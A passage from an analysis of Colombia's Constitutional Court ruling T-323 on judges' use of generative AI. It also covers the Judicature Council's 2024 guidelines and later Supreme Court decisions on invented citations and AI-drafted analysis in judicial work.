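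By these definitions, inter pares seems the better choice. Blanca and her son may form a community with other families whose insurers charge for therapy, but the Court extended the judgment because of the use of AI. People whose judges use AI may be landlords, prisoners or patients, with nothing else in common. The Court may have avoided inter pares because it depends on a specific set of rules, and Colombia had none on AI in the courts. But the Court had just interpreted the constitutional guarantee of due process, which could have served as the framework.

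The choice makes little difference to judges, because the fourth order addresses all judicial staff. It could matter to a litigant who wants to rely on T-323 in a civil or criminal case. In paragraph 408, the Court wrote only that its considerations "may serve as a reference" in proceedings other than tutelas. Its press bulletin is firmer, describing them as applicable to other proceedings where relevant (Corte Constitucional, 2024). A litigant would do well to cite the right to due process too, since it applies in every kind of case.

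### Challenging a decision

The Court named several ways to challenge a ruling that involved AI, apart from its own review of tutelas. A party can ask the same judge to annul the proceedings or to correct the defect at the stage reserved for procedural problems. The judge can also correct it without being asked. The party can raise the matter on appeal or bring a tutela against the ruling.

All these routes depend on knowing that the judge used AI. A judge who conceals this breaches the duty of transparency and makes the breach hard to discover. The Court urged the Judicature Council to find ways to identify such cases.

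Proving improper use may not be enough to overturn a ruling either. Padilla breached two of the three duties, and his decision survived because his own reasoning supported it. A party who can show only that the judge disclosed too little will therefore probably lose. The challenge is stronger if the outcome depended on an invented precedent, or if the judge left the assessment of the evidence to a chatbot. AI can also cause damage earlier in a case. If it invents a formal requirement for taking evidence and the judge relies on it, the court may have to exclude the evidence.

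### Can judges meet these conditions?

The condition on training data is the hardest to meet. Judges must make sure that a system learned from recent, sufficient and relevant material, but companies do not give them the full training data of commercial models. The Court wrote that it was unclear how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, that ChatGPT 3.5 did not meet the standard and that intellectual property rights could limit transparency. On a strict reading, paragraph 372 rules out every model whose full training data judges cannot see, even for the descriptive questions that paragraph 369 allows.

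In the same paragraph, the Court told judges to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose input and output are known but whose processing is not. It cited a definition that includes systems even their creators do not fully understand. All large language models fit that description, so a platform that the judiciary built on one would have the same problem. In paragraph 268, the Court used softer language and asked the courts to prioritize more transparent tools. Judges can meet this condition, and it fits better with the Court's refusal to ban AI.

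Checking also takes time, and the Court conceded in paragraph 362 that a judge who searches with AI and then verifies the results may end up with more work than before. How much more depends on the task. A judge has to read a precedent that a chatbot suggests, but would have had to read it anyway. A summary of a long file saves time only if the judge does not read the whole file, but then the judge cannot be sure that the summary includes everything important.

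In paragraph 300, the Court called its conditions an initial, general approach and wrote that their relevance would need reassessment as law and technology changed and as different branches of the courts found their own uses for AI. Its experiment had used ChatGPT 3.5, and some of its criticisms, such as the one about unsuitable training data, were aimed at that version. If models become more reliable, the case for checking every answer will weaken, but the ban on letting AI decide would remain because the Court based it on the legal requirements for being a judge, not on ChatGPT's error rate.

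## The Judicature Council's guidelines and their application

In T-323, the Corte Constitucional gave the Judicature Council (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura) four months to issue guidelines on generative AI in the courts and told it to circulate the judgment. The Council did so by circular on 23 September 2024 and promised more training through its judicial school. It approved the guidelines on 11 December and issued them on 16 December, four and a half months after the date of the judgment.

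The Council had started work before the Court ruled. *Judicatura respalda la decisión de la Corte Constitucional* (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024), a statement of 13 August, describes working groups that first met in February, an AI course for judicial staff and workshops on Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Most working group members agreed that AI needs more human control the more autonomously it works and the closer it comes to the decision in a case. The Council later built the guidelines around that idea.

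### What court staff were already doing

The Council surveyed judicial staff in July 2024. About 30% of respondents had used AI at work, mostly commercial and free generative tools, and 91.68% thought guidelines were necessary, according to the preamble of the guidelines (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243*, 2024).

*Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) analysed that survey, which had 3,152 respondents, and two surveys of staff on the AI course, with 1,391 respondents at the start and 824 at the end. Gutiérrez, now at the Universidad de los Andes, is the critic of Padilla's ruling. Between 79% and 85% of respondents used free versions of AI tools. Only about a third used AI at work, so these percentages presumably cover only people who use AI, or include private use.

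The most common use was searching case law (59%), which is risky because chatbots invent precedents. About 91% of respondents had received no formal training. Reported use of generative AI rose from 26% at the start of the course to 44% at the end, but far fewer people answered the second survey, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic.

### Who must comply, and for which uses

The agreement binds all magistrates, judges and employees of the judiciary, including its administrative staff. It is only guidance for others involved in court services, such as lawyers. It contains no penalties, so a breach has consequences only under other rules, such as those on judicial discipline or the validity of rulings.

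Article 3 lists fifteen principles, which largely repeat the Court's twelve and add others such as information security. Human control in T-323 protects people after a decision, whereas in article 3.9 it requires staff to scrutinise a tool's sources, limits and faults while using it.

Article 4 sorts 37 permitted uses into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1: administration and support (8 uses) | Drafting official letters; translating documents | The general duties only |
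| 4.2: uses that need detailed review (24 uses) | Summarising final judgments; extracting information from case files | Staff review the results in detail before using them |
| 4.3: uses that need special care (5 uses) | Simulating decisions in a specific case; summarising facts and testimony | Staff pay special attention to transparency, responsibility and privacy |

The tiers partly correct a weakness in T-323, whose transparency rule applies equally to a translation and a legal argument. Some placements are odd. Arithmetic is in the strictest tier, presumably because a wrong sum can change an award or a sentence, but translation is in the lightest, although a mistranslated witness statement could do as much damage.

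For any use outside the list, article 5 allows only generative tools that the Council has provided or approved. This restriction covers little, because the list already includes legal research, drafting procedural orders and structuring arguments. For the listed uses, staff may choose any tool available to them if they comply with article 8.

### Checks and disclosure

Before using generative AI, staff must define the task, consider whether a safer or more reliable kind of tool would do, and make sure the AI tool suits the task (article 6). For a judge looking for a precedent, the safer tool will often be the official case law database. Article 7 requires staff to get training, read the tool's terms of use, and learn what it does well, where it fails and what happens to the data they enter. Under article 9, they must comply with those terms, check that the results are true, relevant and sufficient,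 and check any sources the tool cites.

Article 10 requires staff to disclose their use of generative AI. They must give the most detail when the use affects a substantive decision, and they may put the disclosure in the ruling, a footnote or an annex.

### The Cartagena ruling under the guidelines

The guidelines did not apply in January 2023, but Padilla's ruling is a useful test of them. Article 10 would have required him to disclose:

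- the tool, model and company (ChatGPT, version 3.5, OpenAI)
- the date on which he used it
- that he had read, understood and accepted the terms of use
- what he used it for, and how
- his prompts, meaning the four questions and any other instructions
- where the answers appear in the ruling, marked off from his own text.

Padilla did much of this without being told to. But article 10 does not require judges to record how they checked an answer, so his vague phrase "after corroborating" would have satisfied it, although poor checking was the ruling's most obvious fault. Article 9 would have obliged him to check, but the parties could not have told from his disclosure whether he had.

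Article 8 contains seven duties, and the ruling would have strained at least three of them:

| Duty | Padilla's ruling |
|---|---|
| 8.1: avoid free versions of general or commercial chatbots | Strained: he used the free version |
| 8.2: for tiers 4.2 and 4.3, avoid tools that do not let users learn where the training data came from or how the tool works | Strained: the Court found it unclear how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT |
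| 8.3: do not use AI to assess evidence, examine facts, make value judgments or solve legal problems | Strained: he asked whether an autistic minor is exempt and whether judges should grant such tutelas |
| 8.4: do not apply the law, give reasons or decide by relying exclusively on AI answers | Met for the order as a whole, but doubtful on the insurer's point about disability, which only ChatGPT's text addressed |
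| 8.5: do not use AI that may harm human rights | No clear breach: the Court found no violation of due process |
| 8.6: keep personal, sensitive and confidential data out of tools that keep it, allow sharing or train on it | Met: he entered no personal data about the parties |
| 8.7: do not pass off AI text as your own | Met: he marked the answers |

### Help with reasoning

Article 4.3 permits AI assistance with tasks that affect a decision's reasoning, and "analysis and assistance" with decisions on standardised, recurring legal problems. Article 8.3, however, bars AI from solving legal problems. A tutela over health charges seems to be the kind of recurring case that article 4.3 describes, but the legal problem in it is whether the patient has to pay, which article 8.3 appears to bar AI from solving.

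Article 4 makes its permissions subject to the duties in article 8, so the prohibition should prevail. A judge could then ask a chatbot to find weak points in a draft argument, but could not ask it whether the insurer should win. Simulating a decision in a specific case is harder to reconcile with article 8.3, because a simulated decision includes a solution. The simulation may be defensible if the judge asks for the best case for each side and then decides alone.

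There is a good case for this flexibility. Judges miss arguments, and a tool that produces a strong objection to a draft may prevent a bad ruling. Many staff were using AI before the guidelines existed, and a complete ban would give them a reason to hide it.

However, the Council did not define where help ends and a solution begins. A judge who reads a fluent simulated ruling may also find it hard to reach a different one. In the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026), an order about a lawyer's use of AI, Magistrate Martha Patricia Guzmán Álvarez warned that people trust automated systems too much and that chatbots tend to confirm the premise of a question. Judges are open to the same errors as the lawyers she was writing about.

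The word "exclusively" in article 8.4 causes a similar problem. Read alone, the article would let a judge copy a chatbot's reasoning and add a sentence of his own. Article 3.6 mostly prevents this by forbidding AI to supplant a judge's reasoning or interpretation in any case. The word is still useful because it lets a judge adopt a good argument from a chatbot's answer after reading the authorities behind it. It would be strange to ban a sound argument because of where the judge first saw it. But outsiders can rarely prove that a judge relied exclusively on AI, and one independent ground is enough to rebut the charge.

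### Case data

The guidelines conflict most clearly with T-323 over data, because the Court banned entering non-public case data into privately owned AI. In article 8.6, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura barred personal and confidential data only from tools that appropriate it, allow others to share it or use it to retrain their models. A judge with a paid account whose terms exclude all three practices could therefore upload a medical file under article 8.6 but not under the judgment.

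The Council's version is more practical. It depends on what happens to the data, which is what matters to the patient, and it lets staff use commercial tools for listed tasks such as transcribing hearings and extracting information from files. The Court had also written that its parameters applied until the Council issued guidelines, so it may have expected the guidelines to replace them.

On the other hand, the Court presented its ban as a statement of existing Colombian law, which the Council cannot relax by agreement. Article 3.12 itself requires staff to obey the law on personal data. Judges also have few ways to check whether a company keeps its promises about uploaded files. Until a court resolves the conflict, following the stricter rule is the safe course.

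In other respects the guidelines are stricter than T-323. The Court's ban does not cover final judgments, but article 4.2 allows staff to summarise them only if they leave personal data out of the prompt. A judge would have to remove the parties' names from a published ruling before uploading it. The Court left open the possibility of using an authorised tool specialised in Colombian law to answer questions about how to decide a case, but article 8.3 makes no exception for approved tools.

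Like the Court, Article 8.2 requires knowledge of a tool's training data. Read strictly, this could rule out most commercial models for 29 of the 37 listed uses. But staff may judge a tool by its terms of use and other available sources, so a company's general description of its data may be enough.

### Institutional tools and training

Article 12 requires the Council's digital unit to test possible tools for the whole judiciary, starting with tasks such as sorting files, transcribing hearings and searching case law. The unit must also study generative tools that specialise in Colombian law. The first tools for supporting judges may not create content, interpret facts or solve cases, which are the limits the Court set in T-323. Article 4.3 gives a judge using a commercial chatbot wider permission. One would expect the opposite, since the judiciary can vet its own tools more thoroughly than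 a single judge can vet a commercial one.

Article 13 requires the judicial school to add AI skills to its regular programme and to adapt the teaching to each job and level of knowledge. The entry *Guidelines for the Respectful, Responsible, Safe, and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* in Universidad de los Andes' database of public AI policies lists the 2024 agreement as mandatory and in force.

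### False quotations in a civil ruling

Colombia's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia), the highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases, has since dealt with false sources and AI in three decisions. The earliest came from a debt case in Sincelejo. The creditor asked for an order seizing the debtor's earnings from the city government. A few hours later, the debtor asked the court to close the case because it had been inactive for more than two years. A tribunal closed it on 25 August 2025, holding that the creditor's request came too late to interrupt the two-year period. The tribunal quoted two Supreme Court judgments. Both are real and deal with the subject, but neither contains the passage the tribunal quoted.

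In the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025), the civil chamber annulled the tribunal's order on 5 November and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide the appeal again. The chamber held that judges must verify that their sources are authentic and contain what the judges attribute to them. It relied on the general duty to give reasons and on T-323's passages about hallucinations, which it considered applicable in all contexts. It did not find that the tribunal had used AI and did not need to, because the duty to verify applies whether AI or a clerk invented the quotation.

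The outcome is consistent with T-323. Unlike Padilla, who had other grounds, the Sincelejo tribunal had based its conclusion entirely on the false passages. The chamber also ordered the Council and the judicial school to circulate its decision.

### A draft conviction in Cali

In September 2025, a defence lawyer in a child sexual abuse trial in Cali was preparing his closing argument when he found a draft judgment in the digital case file. It convicted his client, sentenced him to 18 years and bore the judge's signature. The judge said that an employee had uploaded the draft by mistake and that she would still add the closing arguments to it. She refused to step aside, and another judge upheld her refusal.

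The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP21973-2025* (2025) overturned both decisions on 2 December and moved the case to another judge, but did not annul the trial. The criminal chamber held that the draft violated the presumption of innocence and the right to an impartial judge. The same reasoning would apply to a draft that a person had written unaided.

The chamber then addressed the use of AI in the draft. After the victim's testimony, the draft included an analysis that began by thanking the user for sharing the testimony and ended by offering to help write the reasons for the judgment. The analysis assessed the witness's credibility and the standard of proof, and its stated aim was a conviction. The chamber inferred that a generative tool had apparently produced it and cited articles 3.6 and 8.3, which bar AI from replacing a judge's assessment of evidence. The chamber distinguished the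 analysis from a correction of style or a neutral summary, which helps clarify the limits of article 4.3's permission to summarise testimony.

The chamber only urged the Cali court to follow the guidelines in future. The chatbot's opening words suggest that someone had entered a child's testimony about sexual abuse into it, but the chamber did not examine this serious issue or establish which tool was used. Entering the testimony would breach T-323's data ban if a private company owned the tool, and might also breach article 8.6.

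### A lawyer's invented precedents

The third decision is Guzmán's order of 13 February 2026. A lawyer had asked the Supreme Court to review a judgment and cited six nonexistent rulings by the Court. After the Court warned him, he filed a corrected version with four more invented rulings, including dates, case numbers and magistrates' names. He first blamed a transcription error and later admitted that the mistakes possibly came from an AI program.

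The 2024 guidelines do not bind lawyers, so the Corte Suprema de Justicia applied the General Code of Procedure. Guzmán held that lawyers must verify every source they cite and cannot delegate this duty to an assistant or a machine. Failing to verify sources can amount to reckless litigation even without intent to deceive. She fined the lawyer 15 monthly minimum wages, within a legal range of 10 to 50, and referred him to the disciplinary authorities. The fine was near the bottom of the range because the Court had not previously warned lawyers about AI, although his conduct after the warning counted against him.

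Guzmán also explained why invented sources can invalidate a ruling but not normally a lawyer's brief. A ruling needs genuine reasons to be valid. A brief asks the court to act, and the judge can ignore the false source and apply the correct law. Rejecting the brief outright would punish a client who has no control over the citations.

A footnote discloses that she had herself used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, to help write the summary at the end of the order. She cited article 4.2, which permits using AI to summarise decisions, and stated that she had used an anonymised copy and that a human had reviewed the output. The footnote describes the prompt without quoting it, and omits the date of use and any statement about the terms of use. The disclosure was incomplete if article 10's full list applied, but that list is mainly for uses that affect the decision,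 and a summary of finished reasons arguably does not.

A more important flaw is the summary's list of four factors for judges to weigh when a lawyer cites false sources: the number and proportion of those sources, how far they depart from the real text, their role in the argument and the lawyer's later conduct. Guzmán touches on some of these in her reasoning but never sets out the list. The tool may have added it, or she may have cut it from an earlier draft. A lawyer who cites the four factors as the Court's test will be relying on a passage that AI helped to write and that appears only partly in the Court's reasons.
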